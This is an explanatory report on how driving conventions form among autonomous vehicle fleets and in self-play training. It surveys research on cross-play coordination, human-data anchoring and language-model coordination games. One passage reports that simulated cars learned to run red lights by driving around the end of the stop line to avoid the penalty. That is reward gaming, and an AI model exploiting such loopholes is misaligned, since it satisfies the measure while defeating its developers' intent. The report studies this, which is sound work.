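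Updating all the cars together can also make their mistakes coincide. In the hand-worked example, each driver strays independently one time in a hundred, so both stray in the same encounter once in 10,000 times. Two cars with the same faulty software could stray together one time in a hundred. A bad release can therefore upset a convention that would survive almost any number of separate mistakes.

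Sugawara (2011), in *Emergence of Norms for Social Efficiency in Partially Iterative Non-Coordinated Games*, tested unequal payoffs by simulating 40 cars on a ring road, 20 in each direction, with four places too narrow for two cars to pass. If two cars met at a narrow place and both went, each lost 5 points because they had to back out. If only one went, it gained 3 points, and the waiting car's payoff depended on its type, ranging from a gain of 3 for a "generous" car to a loss of 5 for a "self-centered" one.

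Lap times fell as the cars learned, except when all the cars were self-centered. A self-centered car loses 5 points against an oncoming car whether it goes or waits, so it has little reason to wait. "Selfish" cars, which lost only 0.5 points by waiting, still learned to share the road. This is encouraging for robotaxis, since letting another car through usually delays them by a few seconds. A developer would have to penalise delay almost as heavily as a clash to produce self-centered cars.

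### When a small fleet adapts to a large one

A large fleet that never changes its behaviour is like the committed agents in the naming game, but it may not need a critical mass. A single agent that tries a new rule fails to coordinate with any agent that keeps the old one, including those most like it. When a company switches its whole fleet at once, its cars still coordinate with each other.

Suppose 900 cars from one company and 100 from another share the same streets, follow conflicting rules and meet at random. Ignoring human drivers, about 90% of a small-fleet car's encounters are with the other company's cars, compared with about 10% for a large-fleet car. Each cross-company encounter involves both companies, and both have a record of it. But the small company would probably be the one to adapt, because these encounters are a much larger share of its service and changing its rule would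 disrupt fewer cars.

A small fleet can also be the committed one. If a company with 100 cars rarely changes its software and a company with 900 cars updates its software every month, the larger fleet is better placed to adjust.

Human drivers complicate this, because they outnumber both fleets. Suppose a share *x* of them follow rule X and the rest follow rule Y. One company's cars follow X, and the other company's follow Y. Let *h* be the share of the first company's encounters that involve human drivers, and *a* the share that involve the other company's cars. If all failed encounters are equally bad, switching to Y is worthwhile only if

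*a* > *h*(2*x* − 1)

The left side is what the company gains by matching the other fleet, and the right side is what it loses by matching fewer human drivers. If 95% of its encounters are with human drivers and 4% are with the other fleet, it should switch only if fewer than about 52% of human drivers follow X. If more of them do, it should stay with X. The other company then has even more reason to switch to X, because it would match both the majority of human drivers and the first company.

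In most situations, then, human drivers are the committed group. Their habits change slowly, and both companies tune their cars to those habits, so the two fleets can adopt the same rule from them. Where people have no settled habit, their behaviour gives neither company a reason to prefer one rule, and encounters between the fleets matter more.

A company can also avoid the trade-off by having its cars recognise the other fleet. A Waymo could follow one rule with a Zoox and another with everyone else, because a Zoox is easy to identify. This would not work with a privately owned Tesla, which looks the same whether a person or software is driving.

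### When both companies correct the same problem

Adaptation is riskier when both sides do it at once. Suppose each company's car enters a narrow gap first only if it expects to arrive at least a certain time before the other car. Call these margins *t*ₐ for company A and *t*ᵦ for company B. If both are 1 second, both cars wait whenever they would arrive less than a second apart. In general, the range of arrival times in which both wait has a width of

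*S* = *t*ₐ + *t*ᵦ

When *S* is zero, exactly one car goes, except in ties. When *S* is negative, there is a range in which both go.

Company A sees the standoffs in its logs. If B's cars stay as they are, A can fully correct the problem by lowering its own margin from 1 second to −1, so that its car goes unless the other would arrive more than a second earlier. But if B makes the same correction in the same month, both margins become −1, and both cars go whenever they would arrive less than a second apart. If both companies then correct fully again, both margins return to 1 second and the standoffs resume.

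More generally, if A removes a fraction *k*ₐ of the problem in each release and B removes *k*ᵦ, the new width is

*S*′ = (1 − *k*ₐ − *k*ᵦ) *S*

If each company removes half the problem, it disappears in one release. If each removes three-quarters, *S* goes from 2 seconds to −1, then to 0.5, and the swings die out. If each removes all of it, the swings never die out. Testing in simulation doesn't prevent this overcorrection if the other company's simulated cars behave as the real ones did in last month's logs.

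Taking turns prevents this. If A's release comes out first and B waits to see the result, B has nothing left to fix. But the outcome may be unequal. With A at −1 and B still at 1, A's car goes first in every close case while B's passengers wait. B could change that only by disrupting an arrangement that works.

In practice, developers probably make only part of the correction, because two cars that both go are more dangerous than two that both wait. This makes large swings less likely but can leave some of the original standoffs in place. A company can't easily tell from its own logs whether its own release or the other company's reduced the problem, so it may not know how much is left to correct.

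## Road rules learned in simulated self-play

Fleets on real streets can adapt to each other only one software release at a time, but simulated cars can meet billions of times in a few days. Developers who train in simulation often use self-play, in which copies of the driving policy being trained also control the other cars. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the company trains its autonomous trucks this way and describes driving as "a rolling negotiation". Academic and corporate researchers have published more detailed results, which show that copies of one policy can work out rules of the road that nobody gave them, and that some of these rules contradict the traffic code.

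### How self-play training works

Projects differ in the details, but training usually repeats the same loop:

1. The simulator loads a map with lanes, road edges and traffic lights, places cars on it at random, and gives each car a destination.
2. Each car receives an observation, which covers its own speed, the nearby road, and the positions and speeds of nearby cars. It doesn't include where the other cars are heading.
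3. The policy, a neural network, turns the observation into a probability for each possible action, such as braking or steering left. The car picks an action at random, using those probabilities.
4. The simulator moves every car forward by a fraction of a second and assigns rewards, such as +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a crash.
5. After many steps, the training algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and makes the others less likely.
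6. Every car switches to the updated policy, and the loop starts again.

The go-or-wait game shows how a convention can form through this loop. Suppose two cars meet at a crossroads, and the policy receives as input whether its car is on the left or the right. Early in training, by chance, it goes 25% of the time when on the right and 15% of the time when on the left. For the car on the right, going is worth 3 − 13 × 0.15 = 1.05 and waiting is worth 0.3, so training makes it go more often. For the car on the left, going is worth 3 − 13 × 0.25 = −0.25 and waiting is worth 0.5, so training makes it go less often. Each change strengthens the other, until the car on the right always goes and the car on the left always waits.

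If the two starting percentages had been reversed, the policy would have learned the opposite rule and received just as much reward. So a second developer who runs the same program with different random numbers could end up with cars that follow the opposite rule.

Self-play also differs from the experiments in which hundreds of agents learned separately, because all the cars share one network and what one car learns changes every car at once. The cars are like a single company's fleet whose software updates many times a minute.

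### Rules that nobody programmed

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, gave each simulated car 1 point for reaching its destination and deducted 1 for leaving the road or hitting something, with small penalties for jerky driving and slow progress. Both cars in a collision lost the same amount, whoever caused it. The reward included nothing for lanes, signals or priority.

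Each car saw its surroundings through a simulated lidar with a range of 50 metres. The researchers could make this sensor worse by deleting a random share of its rays at every step. In some tests the cars followed fixed paths and chose only their acceleration, while in others they also chose a path. Seven familiar habits appeared:

| Habit | What the simulated cars did |
|---|---|
| Obeying traffic signals | Stopped for one signal value and went on another |
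| Keeping to lanes | Crossed a busy intersection in two lanes on the right-hand side |
| Right of way | Left the intersection in order of arrival about 85% of the time |
| Signalling | Sent a one-bit message about their heading to the car behind |
| Fast lanes | Sorted themselves by speed, with faster cars on the right |
| Safe distance | Kept enough room to slow down safely about 98% of the time |
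| Care at crosswalks | Mostly stayed more than 6 metres from pedestrians |

The 85% figure is only a rough measure of yielding, because it compares the arrival and departure times of all cars at the intersection, including those whose paths never cross.

Imperfect sensors and crowded roads mattered most in the formation of road rules. A car alone on the map ignored traffic signals because it had no reason to stop. A car with perfect sensors could sometimes see that the intersection was clear and cross on red. Removing 25% or 50% of the lidar rays made cars keep to their lanes more consistently, but at 75% training went badly. With few cars around, they drove through the intersection as if it were a roundabout, and they settled into lanes only in denser traffic.

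This makes sense if a rule substitutes for information. A driver can infer from a signal that cross traffic will probably stop, which is useful when the driver can't see that traffic. If the same holds for real vehicles, a developer with excellent sensors may find that its cars are less likely to learn such rules in self-play.

Some of the habits were clearly arbitrary. The cars saw each signal as one of three numbers, not as a colour, so Pal and colleagues had to watch each trained policy to work out which number it treated as red. The fast lane formed on the right, whereas American drivers are used to faster traffic on the left. If two cars whose policies had learned opposite meanings for the same pair of signals met at a crossroads, each facing a different signal, both would go at once. When the signals switched, both would wait.

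### GIGAFLOW and its randomised drivers

A team at Apple repeated the idea on a far larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The team trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. Training used no human driving data and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

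The reward had nine terms. Most of their weights varied at random from one simulated driver to the next:

| Term | Effect | Varies between drivers? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards reaching waypoints and the destination | Yes, in how close the car must get |
| Collision | Penalises crashes, more so at high speed | Yes, from 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | Penalises leaving the road | Yes, from 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Penalises harsh acceleration and sudden changes in it | Yes |
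| Lane | Rewards driving in the lane's direction and near its centre | Yes |
| Speed | Gives a small reward for moving forward | No |
| Reversing | Penalises driving backwards | Yes |
| Red light | Penalises crossing a stop line on red | Yes, from 0 to 1 |
| Time | Charges a small penalty while the car is moving | No |

None of these terms specifies which of two cars should go first. (The main text also mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the formula in the appendix covers only red lights.) But two terms affect standoffs. The researchers found that the speed reward helped prevent gridlock, and they switched off the time penalty for stationary cars to make them more patient.

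The varying weights make drivers behave differently. A driver with a collision weight near zero does little to avoid crashing, and a rare few drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Each car has access to its own weights but not those of other cars, so it has to predict how they will behave from their movements. A fifth of the training episodes have no working traffic lights, so the cars have to handle every intersection without them.

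Self-play comes closest to simulating a street shared by several companies when it randomises how cautious or reckless each driver is. But every driver still runs on the same network, which can learn a single tie-break for who goes first. A car from another developer might fall within the same range of boldness and still follow a different tie-break.

Cooperation developed gradually in one test, where an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway and copies of the policy had to merge. After 100 million training steps (one step is one car moving for a fraction of a second), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps they avoided crashing, but only the cars on the right got through. Cars in the leftmost lane learned to merge later, and unreliably at first. After 100 billion steps, every car got through without incident. The researchers also saw zipper merges appear during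 training, although they had given the cars no rule about taking turns and no examples of it.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then ran the policy on three standard tests without any further training. Each score is out of 100, and the CARLA figure is an average over three sets of routes:

| Test | Best earlier system | GIGAFLOW policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
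| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

These are strong results, particularly because the earlier systems were built or trained for a single test, though they are weaker evidence about conventions. The paper describes driving among human drivers, but in nuPlan and Waymax a formula controlled the other cars, mainly by keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. Only their starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths came from recordings of real traffic. CARLA's traffic follows scripted rules. A car that went first when local custom gave another car priority would often have gone unpenalized.

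The simulated cars drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. All of them were copies of the policy with their weights set for safe driving, so this result shows that the copies' driving habits work together extremely well, but not whether they would work with other drivers' habits.

### Yielding at side roads in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia looked for these habits directly (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*). They trained policies in a similar way on a detailed map of their city, with 436 kilometres of lanes, and eventually want to use the policies in a real car there. Each training episode took place in a square 200 metres across, with 32 cars, some parked vehicles, and pedestrians who walked along fixed routes.

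The map also marks stop lines where drivers on side roads must give way. It doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers treated each one as a yield sign. They didn't reward yielding there or penalize failing to yield.

To see what the policy had learned, the researchers set up 63 conflicts between a car on a main road and a car on a side road. Copies of the same policy drove both cars, and the two would have collided if neither had changed speed. There were no collisions, but the main-road car, which had legal priority, yielded in 59% of the conflicts. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and reran all 63 conflicts, and which car went first changed in only one of them.

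The policy had therefore learned to avoid conflicts without using the stop lines, and it hadn't learned a reversed rule in which main-road cars yield. If the cars had ignored which road was which, the main-road car would have yielded about half the time, and about one in ten sets of 63 conflicts would show it yielding 59% of the time or more by chance. Because the same car went first in 62 conflicts both times, something else about the scene probably determines the order. It could be distance, speed or the angle of the roads, but the study doesn't identify it.

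Whatever the cue is, it works like a convention. Both copies of the policy interpret it the same way, and each goes or waits according to what the other is likely to do. The legal rule would have worked just as well, but a reward based only on crashes and progress does not favor it.

The trouble starts when only one of the cars follows this convention. Take the 37 conflicts in which the copies let the side-road car go first, and suppose that each driver sticks to its own rule:

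| Main-road car | Side-road car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | Self-play policy | Side-road car goes, main-road car waits |
| Driver who follows the law | Self-play policy | Both go |
| Self-play policy | Driver who follows the law | Both wait |
| Driver who follows the law | Driver who follows the law | Main-road car goes, side-road car waits |

The policy and the law each work well alone. Real cars would react to each other, so most of the "both go" cases would probably end in hard braking rather than a crash. Neither a test that used only copies of the policy nor a count of collisions would reveal the problem.

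The policy showed the same pattern at stop signs in CARLA. It treated stopping as a response to other traffic, although the law requires a stop at the line even when there is no other traffic. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 violations. In 62%, the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the line. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

The policy handled pedestrians less well than cars. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, drove in front of them in 15%, and passed behind them in the other 71%. The pedestrians in training never reacted to cars, so the policy had no chance to learn that a waiting pedestrian will start to cross once a driver stops.

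### The red-light loophole and the head-on blockages

Adding a rule to the reward doesn't guarantee that the policy learns it. The Tartu reward penalised crossing a stop line on red, but each line covered only the lane that enters the intersection. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined in CARLA were of this kind. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the Tartu reward, penalises a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the intersection when the light turns red.

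The GIGAFLOW policy ran very few red lights in the same tests, although the Tartu team believes the two rewards were very similar. Scale may partly explain the difference, since the Tartu networks are about a tenth of the size. The Tartu network that completed more of CARLA's routes scored only 17 to 29 out of 100 on them.

The policy also got stuck in some CARLA routes when it pulled out to pass a vehicle ahead while another car was coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither moved. This looks a lot like the robotaxi standoffs on narrow streets, except that the oncoming car was part of CARLA's scripted traffic. In training, the oncoming car had always been a copy of the policy that was also learning to clear jams, so the policy could rely on it to help clear them. The scripted car did not help. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies rely too heavily on other vehicles'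 cooperation.

Each car had a random collision weight between 0 and 1. At the end of training, 49% of collisions involved a car with a weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference. A careful car apparently can't do much to make up for a reckless one, so a developer can't make encounters safe just by tuning its own cars.

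The researchers report that they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded, which makes it hard to apply the obvious fix of rewarding cars for yielding at stop lines. If a side-road car pulls out and a main-road car slows slightly, a program has to determine whether the side-road car cut in or the main-road car let it in. The researchers suggest learning such behaviour from human driving instead.

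### Spiced self-play

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried this with a two-stage method they called spiced self-play.

The researchers first train a small network, called the anchor, to imitate recorded human driving. For any observation, the anchor gives the probability that a human would take each action. They then freeze its weights.

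Second, they train a new policy by self-play. The reward is minimal, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training also adds a penalty whenever the policy's probabilities differ from the anchor's:

total loss = self-play loss + *λ* × *D*

*D* = sum over all actions of *h* × ln(*h* / *p*)

Here *h* is the anchor's probability for an action, and *p* is the policy's probability for it. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. *λ*, which the researchers set to 0.075, controls how much the difference counts. Training minimizes the total loss.

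Suppose the anchor estimates that a human in a certain position would wait 90% of the time and go 10% of the time:

| Policy waits | *D* |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0 |
| 50% of the time | 0.37 |
| 10% of the time | 1.76 |
| 1% of the time | 3.82 |

The penalty rises steeply as the policy stops doing what people usually do. Even a weak penalty can have a large effect on conventions. When one action is much safer than another, the reward outweighs the penalty. But when two conventions earn the same reward, as at the Tartu side roads, a slight penalty can lead the policy to choose the one closer to human habits.

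Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 nine-second traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset. In each scene, a policy drove one car, and every other road user repeated its recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the policy's car and the policy's car was moving towards it.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Collisions when copies drive every car |
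|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. More data reduced them little further, and the differences between the last three rows are within the margin of error. Collisions also became milder. Without human data, 23% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for the spiced policy.

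The spiced policies left the road about twice as often as the policy without human data. The share of scenes completed without any collision or off-road error barely changed, from 96.7% without human data to 96.8% with 30 minutes of it. The human data mainly changed how the policy behaved around others. In the researchers' videos, spiced cars leave longer gaps, cut in less and yield more at intersections. They also take 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the policy without human data, which tends to rush.

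The anchor drives poorly on its own. The one trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of the scenes without an error. The policy learns its skill from about 63 years of simulated driving, and the anchor mostly guides it toward the habits people have when several would work.

A system trained to imitate the full 52 days of driving in the dataset, without self-play, did worse. Its at-fault rate was 1.6%. Counting collisions of every kind, its cars collided in 4.4% of scenes among replayed humans and in 6.1% when copies of it drove every car. Cars that imitate people therefore don't automatically drive safely with each other, perhaps because small errors by one lead another into situations that the recordings don't cover.

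### What replayed traffic cannot test

A replayed driver doesn't react to the policy's car. If a recorded car waited four seconds for the original driver to cross, it will set off after four seconds in the test, even if the policy's car is still in its way. If it went first in the recording, it will go first again, even if the policy's car has clearly claimed the gap. The test therefore checks whether the policy takes its turn in the same order and at about the same time as the original driver. That is useful evidence of shared habits, but it leaves out the adjustments that real drivers make when they disagree.

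Replay also hides standoffs, because a recorded car moves when it did in the recording, whatever the policy's car does. Two cautious cars that would block a real street for a minute could each pass this test.

The score can be misleading. Other policies, trained directly against replayed traffic without self-play, had at-fault rates of only 0.2–0.3% against the replays, better than any spiced policy. Their rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves, because they had adapted to traffic that never responds.

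Human data also helped less in harder scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often, such as merges and busy intersections. In these scenes, adding 30 minutes of human data lowered the policy's at-fault rate from 4.9% to 2.6%, a cut of roughly half instead of two-thirds. Most of the other scenes involve little negotiation, so the lower overall rates probably overstate how well the policy would handle a contested gap.

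### Human driving as a common reference

If two developers each train only in self-play, with copies of their own driving policy, their cars might adopt opposite rules at every side road in Tartu. If both also use human data to penalise departures from how people drive there, the penalty pulls each policy towards the same rule.

Suppose there are two equally good rules for some situation, and each developer's policy ends up with the human one with probability *a*. The chance that the two policies match is

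*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

With no human data, *a* might be 0.5, and the policies match half the time. At 0.8 they match 68% of the time, and at 0.95 about 90%. Reliable agreement therefore requires both developers' policies to follow human habits closely. If one policy does so 95% of the time and the other chooses at random, they still match only 50% of the time.

Companies share a human reference only to the extent that they use the same data. The 30 minutes of human driving came from Waymo's own vehicles, driven by experts. The researchers preferred these drivers partly because they couldn't vouch for the drivers around them. Another company might record ordinary motorists, who roll through stop signs and merge late. Both datasets would show human driving, but they could lead the two fleets to different habits. Public data reduces this risk by letting developers use the same recordings. *SPACeR*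 (2025), an earlier project that combined self-play with a much larger model of human driving, used the same Waymo dataset, so the two projects share a reference even though their methods differ.

The anchor is also weakest where the cars would need it most, such as when two of them are stuck nose to nose between parked vehicles. Half an hour of driving amounts to 200 short clips, and few are likely to show such a standoff. The penalty still applies there, but the anchor's prediction of what a person would do is a guess, and two developers who recorded different half-hours could get different guesses.

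## Driving systems trained apart and tested together

Copies of one driving policy agree on who goes first because they trained together, but they may not agree with a policy from another training run. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, where separately built agents must coordinate the first time they meet. They usually measure it with cross-play, which puts policies from separate training runs in the same scene. Most of the research uses simple games. The results of the few driving experiments differ, mainly because the experiments vary different factors.

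### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game. Two strangers who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Because the levers are all alike, the players can only choose at random, and they average 0.1 points.

In this version of the game, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Two copies that train together will never settle on the 0.9 lever, because any of the others pays more. In the experiment, self-play policies scored 1 with their own copies but failed with policies from other training runs, which had usually settled on a different lever. Two such policies match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Policies trained separately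 would do far better by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, other-play, changes the training. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, meaning the relabellings that leave the game the same, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. In training, the policy then plays with a copy of itself that sees a randomly relabelled version of the game:

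chosen policy = the *π* that maximises the average of *J*(*π*, *φ*(*π*)) over all relabellings *φ*

Here *J* is the expected score and *φ*(*π*) is the relabelled copy. A policy that pulls a 1-point lever now matches its partner one time in nine, while one that pulls the 0.9-point lever always matches, because no relabelling moves that lever.

The method helps less when two cars reach a crossroads together. Suppose that no law or sign gives either of them priority, and that they differ only in that one is on the other's right. Mirroring the scene swaps left and right without changing the payoffs, so it counts as a symmetry. With the payoffs of the go-or-wait game, the averages are:

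| How the two systems trained | Average payoff per car |
|---|---|
| Self-play, and both settled on the same rule | 2.5 |
| Self-play in separate runs, each equally likely to settle on either rule | −1.25 |
| Other-play | 0.42 |

Other-play avoids most of the clashes but loses nearly all the benefit of having a rule. It does better when a feature of the street distinguishes the cars, such as a lay-by beside one of them. The lay-by is beside the same car in the mirror image, so the rule "the car beside the lay-by waits" still applies to the same car, and the average returns to 2.5. Mirroring turns "yield to the right" into "yield to the left", so other-play excludes that rule, even though it is the American tie-break at a four-way stop. A developer would have to remove mirroring from the list of symmetries wherever the law favours one side.

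Other-play also depends on everyone using it. If one company trains with other-play and the other with ordinary self-play, the first always pulls the 0.9 lever and the second never does, so they score zero. They would get 0.11 if both used self-play. Hu and colleagues prove that a developer cannot do better by abandoning other-play if its partner uses it, but a developer has no way to see how a competitor trained its cars. They ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on, and give cars from several firms as their example. The firms would therefore still have to agree on a training method in advance, though not on a list of road rules.

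The card game Hanabi shows how badly self-play can mislead a developer. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, and a perfect game scores 25. Researchers trained 12 policies with each training method, using four network designs and three random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices).

| Training method | Score with own copy | Score with a separately trained partner |
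|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods would score about the same if each policy were tested with copies of itself. In one failed pairing, a policy gave a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as a request to play its second. The card-prediction task, in which a policy also learns to predict whether its own cards are playable, helped slightly more than other-play did on its own. It probably works by tying decisions to facts about the cards instead of to private codes. The equivalent in driving might be to rely more on whether the other car can still stop in time and less on what a small movement is supposed to mean.

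Other-play also worked better with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play policy and 9.15 with a leading self-play policy.

### Learning a convention by watching

A newcomer to a city can observe the local conventions instead of having to guess them. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich studied this situation in *Learning Social Conventions in Markov Games* (2018). As Hu and colleagues summarise it, the method uses a small amount of observed behaviour to guide self-play towards the convention that a group already follows.

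A few observations can be enough because the newcomer only has to choose between conventions, and can learn the rest of the task in simulation. Suppose a city follows either rule X or rule Y, a developer thinks the two equally likely, and 80% of drivers follow the local rule. The developer then sees four encounters that fit X and one that fits Y. Each encounter that fits X multiplies the odds in favour of X by four, and the one that fits Y divides them by four, so the odds are now 64 to 1 in favour of X. Spiced self-play, which needed only half an hour of human driving, probably benefits from the same effect.

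A car could also watch the other car during the encounter itself. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) train an agent to adapt to partners whose habits it has never seen. They start with a small pool of training partners and expand it by adding copies with flipped conventions. If the pool contained only drivers who keep left, for example, the agent would also practise with mirror-image drivers who keep right. In the card game Hanabi, this raised scores with unfamiliar partners by up to 17%.

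The researchers also tested a two-round version of the lever game, in which each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. Against a partner who always pulls the same lever, an agent can guess in the first round and copy the partner in the second, for an average total of 1.1 out of 2. Unlike other-play, this works even if the partner does not use the method.

Copying the other player's last choice works less well if both players do it. If one pulls lever 3 and the other pulls lever 7, and each then copies the other, they swap levers and fail to match again. Similarly, two companies can overshoot when both correct the same standoff between their vehicles in the same month.

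Moving traffic also leaves cars little time to adjust to each other. Two cars stuck nose to nose can try several times to get past, but merging cars often get only one attempt.

### Driving policies from separate training runs

Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) looked for this problem in driving with *Nocturne*, a simulator that uses traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars and hides whatever a human driver could not see. They trained five policies with the same program but different random seeds, then ran every pair in the same 100 scenes, with each policy driving half the cars. Mixing the policies made no clear difference to how many cars reached their destinations or how many crashed.

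This is weak evidence that separately trained policies are compatible, because these policies drove badly. Only about 72% of the cars reached their destinations, and about 20% hit another vehicle or the edge of the road. They did worst when they had to interact with other vehicles, and Vinitsky and colleagues warn that incompatible conventions may appear only once policies become more capable. Also, only about a quarter of the vehicles in the original recordings crossed another vehicle's path, so even completely incompatible conventions would have affected only a minority of them.

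Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. Their method, NOMAD, first trains a policy to imitate human drivers in one city. The policy then practises in self-play on a map of another city, with a penalty for straying too far from the human habits it learned in the first. For each pair of cities, the researchers trained five policies from different seeds and tested all 25 pairings, including each policy with itself. The table shows the stage of training with the highest success rate.

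| From and to | Reached destination, with own copies | Reached destination, with other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Singapore to Boston | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Singapore to Pittsburgh | 86.2% | 85.8% |

At every stage tested, the two rates were within half a percentage point of each other. The scenes last nine seconds, and a car that runs out of time counts as a failure, so a large increase in standoffs would have shown up in the rates. A small increase might not have, because mismatched conventions that spoiled one trip in 500 would hardly change the averages.

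Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the shared human starting point and the penalty for leaving it. The result supports human data as a common reference, but it doesn't show that self-play alone produces compatible cars. The researchers also trained policies from scratch on the Singapore map, without human data. These policies reached their destinations about 99% of the time but drove less like people. Cross-play between them would have been a more demanding test, but the published cross-play results cover only policies with the human starting point.

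The policies also succeeded on fewer trips when recordings of human drivers replaced the other simulated cars. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policies had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on the other car to cooperate. If so, the five policies shared habits that people don't. But recorded cars can't cooperate, so some of the drop would have happened even if the policies had learned human conventions perfectly.

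### When the rules differ on purpose

An experiment with language models found a far larger problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report organised by researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two copies of GPT-3.5 that were given extra training. One was trained to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. A third model described pictures of traffic scenes in words, and each copy then chose an action.

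The pair failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. The gap is much too large to be chance. It is relevant to specification because each model had learned a good rule, and following that rule caused the failure.

The experiment can't show how often real cars would clash, because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, whereas two companies in Austin would both train their cars to pull over to the right. The models were also general-purpose chatbots, several generations old, which chose what to do based on descriptions of a scene and had never controlled a car. The comparison changes two things at once, because the models without extra training were alike and had not been trained on either rule. Pairing two models trained on the American rule would show how much of the failure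 came from the conflict.

Newer models still have trouble coordinating when researchers don't deliberately create a conflict. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models from several developers in nine small games. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or off as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal.

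The light works perfectly if both players know what it means, but they have had no chance to agree. If each picks a meaning at random, they average zero, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Most pairs of models from different developers still scored well below 5. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its choice as the usual or natural one. Gemini's code worked well when it played with itself.

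Some models wrote a complete strategy as a computer program instead of choosing move by move. Many of these programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so paired the lit lamp with the cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so paired the lit lamp with the dog. Even a seemingly neutral rule such as alphabetical order can fail, because in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*). Two cars that both follow "first to arrive goes" but measure arrival times differently have a similar problem.

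More capable models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, usually found the safe option, while its much larger relative Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't.

The researchers gave the models a shared written principle, which was to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention or on a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. Models that chose move by move then consistently removed the wall. Across the nine games, the principle reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less with the models that wrote programs. It also made models too cautious in games where they needed to form a convention as they played, because they kept choosing the safe option. This is a serious drawback for cars, because the safe option on a narrow street is usually to wait, and if two cars both wait, neither gets through.

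*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) tested five recent language models on 6,924 moments from encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. The models generally struggled to coordinate with people, and prompting methods that had worked in simpler games didn't significantly reduce the estimated chance of a collision. The models responded to recorded moments and didn't play out whole encounters, so these results are also limited evidence of what would happen on a street.

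### A different seed or a different company

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Nocturne and NOMAD, the policies in each test differed only in their random seeds. Cars from two companies differ in many more ways:

| What differs | Between seeds? | Between companies? | What could go wrong at a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices in training | Yes | Yes | The systems settle on opposite rules that work equally well |
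| Driving data | No | Yes | One treats a rolling stop as claiming a turn and the other doesn't |
| Reward | No | Yes | One gives up waiting much sooner |
| Sensors | No | Yes | They disagree about which car arrived first |
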